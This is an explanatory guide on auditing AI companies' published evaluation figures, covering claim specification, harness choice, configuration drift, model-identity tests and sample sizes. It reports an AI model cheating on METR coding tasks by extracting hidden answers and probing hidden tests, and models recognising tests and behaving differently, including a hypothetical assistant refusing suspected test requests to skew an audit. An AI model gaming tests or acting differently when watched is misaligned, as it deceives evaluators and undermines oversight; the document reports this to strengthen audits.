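Specifying the claim also gives the developer a chance to narrow it. If the auditor asks which requests the 3.0% covers, the invented developer might answer "polite requests in English", which would make the figure easier to confirm but much less useful. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. If the developer's written specification is narrower than its published sentence, the auditor should say so in the report or ask the developer to correct the sentence.

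### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, the nonprofit METR estimated the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it can complete with a 50% success rate. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

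METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways.

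If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's standard rule, the estimate is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If cheating counts as success, the estimate is more than 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. If METR discards the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

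Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a model's limits. It is also doubtful that the remaining attempts are a fair guide to the discarded ones if the model cheats most when it can't solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as failure can underestimate the model, because it might have been able to solve the task properly. Still, failure seems the right score for a claim about what a customer can rely on the model to do within the rules. METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities.

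METR's standard rule at least predates the result, so METR can't have chosen it to suit the number. METR also believes that the prompts in its test software and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so these are settings to record. The post begins by disclosing that METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text, a kind of disclosure that Staufer and colleagues rarely found. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

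The invented developer's claim also needs a rule for unclear cases, such as requests that time out without an answer. Suppose that 50 of the 2,000 requests did. If the developer counted the time-outs as harmless, the 60 harmful answers would make 3.0%. Dropping the time-outs would give 60 in 1,950, or 3.1%. Counting them as harmful, on the theory that the assistant had begun to write something it shouldn't, would give 110 in 2,000, or 5.5%. The third choice is hard to defend, but an auditor should choose the rule before knowing how many time-outs there are.

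### Two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. People can solve all of them. The score depends on how few moves the model needs compared with people, so a score of 60% does not mean the model solved 60% of the games. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

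The main difference was the harness, the software that passes each game to the model and determines what it can remember. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using its earlier work. The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, as the full results show.

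| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At maximum effort, the scores in the two harnesses are 62.7% and 98.6%. Reasoning effort hardly changes the score in the Provider Adapter harness but changes it by 45 points in the Standard harness. Someone who specified only "GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness" could therefore honestly report any of four quite different scores.

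Two months earlier, OpenAI had argued for its preferred settings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It describes how the official harness at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argues that these settings match how its models run in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product.

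OpenAI obviously benefits from the higher number, but its argument is reasonable if the question is how well the product works. ARC Prize wants to know how models from different companies compare when each gets the same minimal interface, and it believes that a future human-level AI should manage under those conditions. It now publishes both results with labels. An auditor would want the settings in ChatGPT to check a claim about what its users get, and would probably want the Standard harness to check a claim that one company's model beats another's.

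Two models' scores can be compared fairly only if they come from the same harness. Astra's 99.9% circulated widely beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. TNW, which admits that its own launch coverage made this mistake, gives the like-for-like comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

### How large a difference matters

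Even with a complete specification, a fresh test of the invented assistant will almost never give exactly 3.0%. Before testing, the auditor has to decide the largest gap between the true rate and the reported rate that would not matter. This is called the tolerable difference, and accountants have long had a way of thinking about it.

Under the FRC's *ISA (UK) 320* (2025), an error in a company's accounts is material if it could reasonably influence the economic decisions users make based on those accounts. The auditor considers the common needs of users as a group, and may assume that they know something about business and accept that some figures are uncertain. To set the threshold for materiality, auditors often start with a percentage of some total in the accounts. The FRC's examples are 5% of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer and 1% of revenue or expenses for a not-for-profit body, but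 it stresses that the choice is a matter of judgement.

The percentages don't work well for failure rates. Five percent of 3.0% is 0.15 percentage points, or three answers in 2,000, and two runs of the same test could easily differ by more than that. Auditors can still start from users' decisions. Suppose the invented assistant's main customers are schools, which would buy it at a harmful-answer rate of 3% or 4% but would insist on extra filters at 5%. The tolerable difference is then two percentage points. In a year with a million harmful requests, a rate of 5% instead of 3% would mean 50,000 harmful answers instead of 30,000.

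A tolerance of two percentage points may be too wide for some readers. A true rate of 4.9% would fall within it, even though that is more than 60% higher than the published figure. If users would care about a difference of that size, the auditor should set a smaller tolerance and expect to test more requests.

The FRC also tells auditors to consider an error's nature as well as its size, so a small error can still be material. A single answer with usable instructions for a weapon could matter to the schools even if the average were exactly 3.0%. Auditors can also set a lower threshold for part of the accounts where users would care about smaller errors. The equivalent here might be a separate 1% limit for requests about self-harm.

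Accountants then do their detailed work to a stricter figure, called performance materiality, because several small errors can add up to a material one and they will miss some errors. They call this figure "tolerable misstatement" when they apply it to a sample, according to INCP's *Clarified auditing standards*, an explanation of the US rules from a Colombian accountants' institute. In the invented audit, the equivalent would be an allowance for harmful answers that the graders miss. If missed answers could make the true rate half a percentage point higher than the measured rate, the sample would have to rule out a measured rate of 4.5% to rule out a true rate of 5.0%.

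The auditor should record the tolerable difference, and the reasons for it, before seeing any results. The FRC requires auditors to revise materiality if they learn something that would have led them to set a different amount at the start, and to document the change. News that hospitals were also buying the assistant might justify tightening the tolerance, but a disappointing test result doesn't justify loosening it. The International Network recommends preregistration, in which testers write down and approve their experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they start working with the model.

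### The invented claim in testable form

With these choices made, the invented developer and its auditor could agree on the following.

| Element | Agreed wording (invented) |
|---|---|
| Target population | Single-message requests in English for help with anything on the developer's list of prohibited uses, in the mix that users send |
| System and settings | Version 4.2 of the assistant on the public website, with default settings and all filters on |
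| Attempts | One answer per request; the auditor resends a request only if it times out |
| Scoring rule | An answer is harmful if it contains prohibited help that a user could act on, even if it opens with a refusal |
| Averaging | Harmful answers divided by all answers |
| Date | The version available on September 1, 2026 |
| Reported average | 3.0% |
| Tolerable difference | 2.0 percentage points above the reported average |
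| Decision rule | Accept the claim only if the evidence rules out, with 95% confidence, a true rate of 5.0% or more |

The tolerance applies only upwards because a school that relied on 3.0% would not be worse off if the true rate were 1%. For a reported accuracy score, the tolerance would apply only downwards. A figure that buyers use to rank competing products may need a tolerance in both directions, since an error either way could change the ranking.

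The decision rule requires enough evidence for the claim before the auditor accepts it. Under the more common approach, the auditor would accept the 3.0% unless the test result differed significantly from it, which makes a false claim more likely to pass when the test is small. Suppose the auditor sends only 100 requests and gets six harmful answers. If the true rate were 3.0%, six or more would turn up about 8% of the time, so by the usual 5% standard the result doesn't contradict the claim. But it is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 11.5%. Under the agreed rule, the auditor could neither accept the claim nor conclude that the rate was 5.0% or more, and would need a larger sample to settle the matter.

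## Making sure the system tested is the one people use

The hypothetical developer's claim now covers version 4.2 of its assistant on the public website, with default settings and all filters on. The auditor still has to get access to that system and make sure every test runs on it. This is difficult because systems with the same model name can behave differently.

### A score for a variant that nobody could download

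In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and published its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, so anyone could run it. Meta's announcement also gave a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score came from "an experimental chat version", not the model that people could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer.

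LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the variant's answers in them were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. AI News reports that when LMArena then scored the public version, it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The variant's score of 1417 may have been accurate, but an auditor who confirmed it by repeating the test on the variant would not have learned how well the public version performed.

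*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of LMArena's data, found that Meta tested 27 private variants on the site in March 2025 alone. Testing many variants raises the best score even if none is better than the others. If 27 equally good variants each get a rating with some random error, the highest will on average be about two standard errors too high. The count doesn't prove that Meta chose its variant by its score, but it is a good reason to ask any developer how many versions it tested before publishing a figure.

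LMArena's policy, last updated in September 2025, limits the leaderboard to publicly available models. If a model collected votes before its release, LMArena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Companies may still test several variants privately. They may also choose the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, so a listed model could be following instructions that it doesn't receive when people use it elsewhere.

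### What each kind of access allows

An auditor can reach an AI system in several ways, and each supports a different conclusion about its average behaviour.

| Access | What the auditor can reach | What a test can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The website, app or API (a connection for other software) that customers use | The rate that users of that interface get during the test |
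| Privileged interface | The same service with extras, such as a fixed model version, token probabilities or filters that the auditor can switch off | The rate under the chosen settings, and how much each setting changes it |
| Model internals | The weights and the calculations inside the model | The rate for the model alone, without the product's filters or routing |
| Company's test environment | A copy of the product that the company keeps for testing | The rate for the copy, which applies to the product only if their configurations match |

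More access doesn't always bring the auditor closer to what users experience. Suppose the invented model would give harmful answers to 9% of harmful requests without filters, and the filters stop two-thirds of those answers. An auditor with only the weights will measure 9%, which neither confirms nor refutes the reported 3.0%. An auditor using the public website will measure about 3.0% but won't know how much of the protection comes from the filters. An auditor with a privileged interface that can turn the filters off can measure both rates and warn readers that the rate of harmful answers would triple if the filters failed.

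The website and the API may also be different systems. A company can add instructions and filters to its website but leave API customers to supply their own. API tests are easier to automate, but an auditor who uses one to check a claim about the website should first confirm that both have the same configuration. The same check is needed for the road-safety chatbot that Verify-AI tested in a staging environment, which may be configured differently from the version people use.

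Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, which rarely reveal the exact conditions of a company's own tests. They want auditors to have deep, secure access to non-public information. To check a reported average, auditors would probably do best to send requests through the public interface and inspect confidential records of which version, filters and servers handled them.

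### Configuration drift

Configuration drift is a change in a system's behaviour caused by the setup around the model rather than the model itself. A company can edit the system prompt, tighten a filter, connect a new search tool or send some requests to different servers, sometimes by accident, without changing the model's name.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the company's infrastructure that made some answers from its Claude models worse between August and early September 2025.

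The first fault appeared on August 5, when some short requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 model began going to servers set up for very long documents. It affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers misdirected many more requests, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

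The second fault, on servers with Google's TPU chips, occasionally made the model choose very unlikely tokens (words or pieces of words), so an answer in English might contain a Thai greeting. The third, caused by a bug in the software that prepares programs for the same chips, could remove the most likely next token from the model's options. Anthropic found that the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next.

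Customers could also use Claude through Amazon and Google, where the routing fault affected very few requests. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004%, or one in 250,000, on Google's Vertex AI. An auditor who tested Sonnet 4 only through Google would almost certainly have missed it.

Suppose the invented assistant has a similar fault, and misrouted requests draw harmful answers 10% of the time instead of 3%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the average rises only to 3.06%, which no practical sample could distinguish from 3.0%. In the worst hour, with 16% misrouted, it rises to 4.1%. An auditor who sent all 2,000 requests during that hour would report its rate as the normal one, and an auditor who finished a week earlier would miss the problem.

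Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, its follow-ups were likely to go there too. Some users therefore had a much worse experience than the average suggests, while others noticed nothing. When routing is sticky, an auditor who sends 2,000 requests from one account may learn little more about how often requests are misrouted than one who sends a handful. Spreading the requests over different accounts, days and hours helps with both problems.

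Anthropic's own tests had not caught the faults. The company runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, and releases changes to small groups first, but it says the evaluations missed the faults because they were too noisy and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy controls also kept engineers from reading many of the conversations that had gone wrong. It has promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the live service. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on its public status page, marks the incident as resolved on September 17, six weeks after the first fault appeared. Auditors should check such pages for incidents that overlap with their tests, but a fault may be weeks old before anyone reports it.

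All of this is the company's own account, including its statement that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Users don't always accept such accounts. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had cancelled their subscriptions in a new backlash over Claude Code's performance, and that at least one said a further postmortem had not convinced them that Anthropic had found every problem. Such complaints are a good reason to repeat a test, though they don't measure a failure rate.

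Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. For the invented assistant, those conditions would include version 4.2 of the model, the system prompt, the filters and the routing rules.

### One model on many companies' servers

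When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can sell access to it, and each has to configure it correctly. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi K2 models, found that K2's quality varied between these vendors. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) presents an open-source test that customers can use to compare vendors.

The test focuses on tool calls, the structured instructions a model uses to make other software run a search or edit a file. As EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains, the tester sends Moonshot's official set of prompts to a vendor. The tester then compares the results with those from Moonshot's own API, looking at when the model calls a tool and what the calls contain.

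Comparing how often a model calls tools can give a different answer from comparing whether the calls are correctly formatted. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* lists results from November 15, 2025, in which the official API made 1,958 tool calls and the vendor Fireworks made 1,703, all in the correct format. A tester who checked only the format would have rated them equal, even though the model on Fireworks made 13% fewer calls. Some of that gap could be chance, since the model's answers vary from run to run.

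Many of the discrepancies had simple causes. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, incorrect decoding parameters, the settings that control how the model picks each token, caused a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores users reported. Moonshot responded by enforcing a temperature of 1.0 on its API when the model is in thinking mode. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post about a widely used program for running models, describes a less obvious cause, an outdated chat template. This file arranges a conversation into the form the model expects, and the post advises users to choose copies of K2 with a recently updated one. Two vendors with identical weights could still get different results if one had an old template.

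Moonshot released a broader set of checks alongside its K2.6 model. A vendor must first show that its API enforces the right parameters. The other five checks test for particular faults: a five-minute test of reading text in images, a test of how the vendor prepares images, a mathematics test with very long answers, the tool-call test, and a programming test. The long answers expose memory errors and loss of precision that short benchmarks miss. The whole set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia H20 chips each.

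Moonshot sells access to its own API and says in its newsletter that the official version performs better at tool calls, so it benefits when other vendors do badly. An auditor can repeat most of the checks because they are open source. The comparison still treats Moonshot's API as correct, so the auditor would need to confirm separately that the API hadn't changed over time.

### Testing whether an interface serves the claimed model

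A vendor could also run a cheaper model than the one it advertises. A common way to save money is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits and slightly changes the model's answers. Asking the model what it is does little to reveal the substitution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models usually gave only their family name and developer, and that fewer than 5% of direct questions about size or quantization drew a reliable answer.

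*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns the problem into a statistical test. The auditor needs a reference copy of the claimed model and then follows these steps.

1. Choose a set of prompts, such as 25, and use the same settings for the reference copy and the interface.
2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from each of them, or 250 answers on each side.
3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token or character.
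4. Work out the average similarity between two reference answers (A), between two interface answers (B), and between a reference answer and an interface answer (C).
5. Calculate the gap, A + B − 2C. This is an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD.
6. Shuffle the answers between the two groups at random, recalculate the gap, and repeat this hundreds of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one.
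7. Conclude that the models differ if the p-value is below a threshold chosen beforehand, such as 5%.

Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two interface answers at 13, and one of each at 10. The gap is 12 + 13 − (2 × 10) = 5. If the interface served the claimed model, all three averages would be about the same and the gap would be close to zero.

A test's power is the chance that it detects a real difference. In simulations with quantized and watermarked models (a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the text), Gao and colleagues got a median power of 77.4% with ten answers per prompt. They detected complete substitutions every time, except between members of Meta's Llama family, where power was about 75%. The test had much less power to distinguish 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones.

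They then tested 31 commercial interfaces for Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 gave different answers from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, which was one of the nine vendors and among those that passed every test. The paper discloses his connection and says that the vendors didn't know of the research before its release.

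A failed identity test doesn't show that the answers are worse. On programming problems, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between the MMD and differences in accuracy (an R² of 0.39). Harmless differences can also trigger the test. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found that it flagged one vendor's copy of a Mistral model in every trial because the interface left out the space at the start of each answer. After they restored the space, the rate fell to 21%.

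Zhu and colleagues propose a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the interface. The auditor sends 100 ordinary prompts to the interface and gets 100 answers to each from the reference copy. The auditor scores each answer by how predictable its tokens are to the reference model, using the logarithm of each token's place in that model's list of likely next tokens. The auditor then finds where the interface's answer to each prompt ranks among the 100 reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 100 ranks should be spread evenly over the scale if the models are the same, so if they cluster at one end, the models differ.

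The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven they are. With the n ranks in ascending order, r₁ to rₙ, it is

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]².

The bracketed term compares each rank with the place it would have if the ranks were evenly spaced. A large total is evidence of a different model.

Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests using 100 calls to the interface for each. They varied the share of requests sent to a substitute from none to all and averaged each test's power, or chance of detecting the substitution, over that range. A score near 1 means that a test catches even occasional substitution.

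| Substitute | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| The same three models, 8-bit | 0.05 to 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Gemma or Mistral with hidden jailbreak instructions | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

Both tests are good at detecting hidden instructions that change a model's behaviour but poor at detecting 8-bit quantization. They also raised too many false alarms when Zhu and colleagues ran the same model on another type of Nvidia chip. The rank test reported a difference in 6% to 9% of trials and the MMD test in 8% to 14%, when both should have done so in about 5%.

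Cai and colleagues are more pessimistic. In their experiments, the MMD test detected quantized versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. With a larger model, it did no better than chance when the substitute answered a fifth of the requests. Benchmarks were also little help, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and a quantized version scored 77.8%. Even with settings meant to remove randomness, answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from a local copy of the same model.

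These limits matter less when an auditor is only checking a reported average. If a substitute that gives harmful answers 5% of the time handled a fifth of the requests to the invented assistant, the overall rate would be 3.4%, well within the two-point tolerance. If the substitute's rate were 30%, the overall rate would be 8.4%, and an auditor testing the public interface would find the problem without knowing about the second model. An identity test becomes important when the auditor wants to apply a result from one interface to another or attribute it to the named model.

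In the first of those uses, a test that finds no difference is weak evidence that none exists, because a small sample could easily miss one. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) develops MMD tests that can provide positive evidence that two sources are close enough. The auditor has to decide beforehand what counts as close enough, much as the auditor in the invented audit sets a tolerable difference.

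### Closed models and changes over time

The MMD and rank tests need a trustworthy reference copy of the model. Anyone can get one for Llama, but only the developer has the weights of a closed model. For the invented assistant, the auditor could ask to collect reference answers in the developer's test environment, using the same system prompt and filters as the website. The auditor could then compare them with answers from the public interface.

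If the developer refuses, the auditor can compare the interface's later answers with its earlier ones. This can show whether something changed between the first request and the last, but not which model was there at the start. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) says that most interfaces have no independent monitoring because of the cost of existing methods.

That paper's cheaper method uses log probabilities, numbers that show the probability the model assigned to each token. These numbers vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the method checks for a shift larger than the normal variation. It can detect a single step of fine-tuning, which is a very small amount of extra training. But it requires the provider to supply log probabilities, and many don't. When Cai and colleagues surveyed 11 providers in March 2025, four of them, including Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock, offered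 none.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) gets similar accuracy from the text alone. The auditor first searches for prompts where two tokens are almost tied as the most likely next token. At a low temperature, a model nearly always outputs the most likely token, so even a slight change in the model can turn an even split between the two into one token appearing much more often. These prompts were easy to find on most commercial models. The method costs a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method.

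*AgentProv* (2026) extends identity testing to agents, systems that act through tools, by comparing how often two systems choose each tool in a set of standard situations. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts tests of overall patterns with checks in which the auditor and provider share a sampling seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. Sharing a seed lets the auditor compare individual answers, but it requires the provider's cooperation.

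None of these methods shows whether a change made the system better or worse, so fixing a security problem will trigger the same alarm as breaking a filter. The auditor of the invented assistant could send a few dozen near-tie prompts each day during the test. If the answers shift on day nine, the auditor should ask the developer what changed and separately analyse the results from before and after the shift.

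Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that can prove which software and weights are running. In their trial, the protection reduced tokens per second by about 3% under heavy load. This approach would require customers to trust the chip's manufacturer and providers to agree to use the system. For now, Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test can reliably catch a provider determined to hide a substitution.

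### When the company or the model recognises the test

A company could treat an auditor's requests differently from everyone else's. Cai and colleagues study this threat, among others, and warn that tests with well-known prompts are especially vulnerable. Even without fraud, a support team that knows about an audit may give the auditor's account a fast server or fix its problems first.

The model may also recognise that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured this ability with 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Both did better on transcripts of AI agents doing tasks than on ordinary chats.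 The models tested are now more than a year old, and newer ones may well be better at it.

A model may answer differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic published some evidence of this when it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The model said it suspected a test in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor, a figure that excludes any suspicions it didn't state. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with suspecting a test, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

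The effect on a reported average could be large. Suppose the invented assistant recognises a quarter of the auditor's requests as tests and refuses them all. If its true rate of harmful answers is 4%, the auditor will measure 3%. If it recognises 40% of the requests, a true rate of 5% will also be measured as 3%, and the auditor will accept a claim that should fail, even with a larger sample.

An auditor can look for signs that a system behaves differently when it detects a test by sending the same harmful requests in two forms, one worded like a benchmark question and one like a message from a user. If the second form draws many more harmful answers, the system may be detecting the test from the benchmark wording. Requests worded that way may also be easier to refuse, so the comparison is only suggestive.

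### Making the test look like ordinary use

The best way to keep a provider from picking out test requests is to use ones that resemble what people really send. Zhu and colleagues drew their prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, partly for this reason. Real requests also make a better sample, because requests that an auditor writes, or has a model write, tend to be tidier, with complete sentences and an obvious point.

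The auditor's accounts should also look ordinary, which means paying the normal price, signing up in the normal way and keeping the default settings. The company can agree to this by contract without telling its product team which accounts are the auditor's. Someone senior at the company, perhaps in its legal department, may need to know, so that the auditor isn't mistaken for an attacker.

Testing harmful requests from ordinary accounts is difficult because many companies suspend users who repeatedly ask for prohibited help, and an account that sends 2,000 such requests in a day would soon stand out. If the company exempts the auditor from suspension, it has to know which accounts are the auditor's, and the test no longer shows how the service treats everyone else. The auditor of the invented assistant could instead spread the requests over 100 accounts, with 20 each, and mix them with harmless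 questions. If the developer still suspends some accounts, the auditor should record the unanswered requests separately, because counting them as refusals would make the assistant look safer than it is for a first-time user.

Unannounced timing makes it harder for a company to prepare for a test. The company could agree to be tested within a three-month period without learning the dates. The auditor would send requests on different days and at different hours, which would also have helped with faults like Anthropic's. The company could still improve its filters for the whole three months, but its users would benefit from that too.

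After the test, the auditor can ask for the server records of the test requests and of a random selection of other users' requests from the same period. If both groups went through the same model version and filters, and were split between the types of server in similar proportions, it is much less likely that the company gave the test requests special treatment. The company keeps those records, so the auditor has to check whether anyone could have altered them. Even accurate records can't rule out that the model itself recognised a request as a test.

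## Choosing the inputs and how many to run

The auditor of the hypothetical assistant has an agreed claim to test and access to the right system, but still needs requests to send. Where the requests come from determines which claim the result can support, and how many there are and how similar they are to one another determine how precise the result is.

### Four sources of requests

| Source | What agreement with 3.0% suggests | What disagreement could mean |
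|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 of the developer's requests | The developer reported its own test accurately | The developer scored or recorded answers differently, or the assistant has changed |
| A random part of those requests | The same, less precisely | The same, or an unlucky draw |
| New requests written to the same specification | The figure holds beyond the original requests | The originals were easier, the model had already seen them, or the auditor read the specification differently |
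| Requests that users really sent | The figure describes what users get | Real requests differ from the specification in mix or wording |

The first two sources test only a claim about the developer's own list. If experts have to score the answers, a random sample of the list is often enough. The auditor should get the complete list and draw the sample, because a developer could leave out the awkward requests. Drawing 500 of the 2,000 requests gives a smaller standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) than drawing 500 from an unlimited supply, because the auditor has seen a quarter of the list. The standard error is multiplied by √(1 − 500/2,000), or about 0.87.

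New requests test the broader claim only if they match the specification. Rewording the developer's requests produces near copies with the same weaknesses, but writers who start from scratch may write harder or stranger requests. Auditors can check for a mismatch by shuffling the old and new requests together and asking reviewers to tell them apart. If reviewers can do this easily, the two sets probably differ in a way that affects the result.

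A sample of real use fits the agreed claim best, because the claim's target population is harmful requests "in the mix that users send". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also advises testers to approximate real use in prompt format, interaction style and complexity. But finding harmful requests in real use can take a lot of work. If one request in 100 is harmful, the auditor has to search about 63,000 to find 630. A filter for likely candidates would save most of that work, but it would miss harmful requests with innocent wording, and those may be the ones the assistant answers. The company would also have to protect its users' privacy, perhaps by letting the auditor work inside its systems.

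A small sample of real use is still valuable because the auditor can use it to estimate how common role-play and other types of request are, then write new requests in those proportions. This seems the best main test for the invented audit. Rerunning some of the developer's own requests could help explain any difference in results.

### Requests the model has already seen

Contamination occurs when test items, or text very like them, end up in a model's training data. The model may then do better on the test than on unseen items of the same kind. Keeping the items private reduces the risk. In July 2026, NIST announced an evaluation programme that tests models on datasets that developers can't access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

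An auditor who tests a company's live product has less protection, because every request goes to the company's servers. Unless a contract forbids the company from training on those requests, the auditor should not reuse them in later tests.

Contamination is harder to define for refusals than for exam questions. Developers train models on harmful requests to teach them to refuse, and users benefit if the models learn to refuse other harmful requests too. The reported average is misleading only if the model has learned to refuse the test requests in particular.

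A higher failure rate on new requests doesn't prove contamination, because the new requests may be harder. Suppose the invented assistant gives harmful answers to 3% of the developer's requests and 5% of the auditor's new ones. The auditor could send both sets to an older model trained before the developer wrote its requests. If the older model fails on 8% of each set, the new requests are probably no harder, which makes contamination or tuning more likely. If it fails on 8% of the developer's set and 13% of the auditor's, difficulty alone could explain the assistant's higher failure rate. This evidence is only suggestive, because models have different weaknesses.

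### How many requests the invented audit needs

Under the agreed rule, the auditor accepts the 3.0% only if the evidence rules out a true rate of 5.0% or more with 95% confidence. A test that hardly ever accepted anything would satisfy that rule, so the auditor also needs a reasonable chance of accepting an accurate claim. The usual target is 80%. The auditor therefore wants a sample size and a pass mark for which:

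- an assistant with a true rate of 5% passes at most 5% of the time, and
- an assistant with a true rate of 3% passes about 80% of the time.

The normal approximation, which treats the count of harmful answers as following a bell curve, gives the sample size:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.03 × 0.97)) / (0.05 − 0.03)]² ≈ 630.

Each square root is the standard deviation of a single answer, scored 1 if harmful and 0 if not. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the two error rates, since a bell curve has 5% of its area beyond 1.645 standard deviations on one side and 20% beyond 0.842. The denominator is the gap the test has to detect. The formula squares it, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample.

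At a true rate of 5%, the auditor would expect 31.5 harmful answers in 630. The pass mark has to be far enough below that to make a lucky pass rare:

31.5 − 1.645 × √(630 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 22.5.

So the assistant passes with 22 harmful answers or fewer.

The count is really a whole number that follows the binomial distribution, so the auditor should check the plan exactly. If the true rate is p, the chance of passing is

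P(X ≤ 22) = Σ C(630, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁶³⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to 22,

where C(630, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 630 answers are harmful.

| True rate | Chance of 22 or fewer harmful answers in 630 |
|---|---|
| 2% | Over 99% |
| 3% | 80.3% |
| 4% | 30% |
| 5% | 4.4% |

The plan meets both targets. A pass mark of 23 would not, because an assistant with a true rate of 5% would then pass 6.7% of the time.

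If the true rate is 4%, the reported figure is within the tolerance of two percentage points, but the assistant would still fail the test 70% of the time. A failure therefore shows only that the auditor couldn't confirm the claim with 630 requests. The auditor would need about 2,740 requests to give an assistant with a true rate of 4% an 80% chance of passing. To allow for harmful answers that the graders miss, the auditor could rule out 4.5% instead of 5.0%, which would raise the original 630 requests to about 1,040.

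### Why "no significant difference" is not confirmation

The table compares the agreed rule with the more common approach of accepting the 3.0% unless the result differs significantly from it. The tests are one-sided at the 5% level.

| Rule | Requests | Accepts if | Chance of accepting a true 3% | Chance of accepting a true 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No significant difference | 100 | 6 or fewer are harmful | 97% | 77% |
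| No significant difference | 630 | 26 or fewer are harmful | 96% | 18% |
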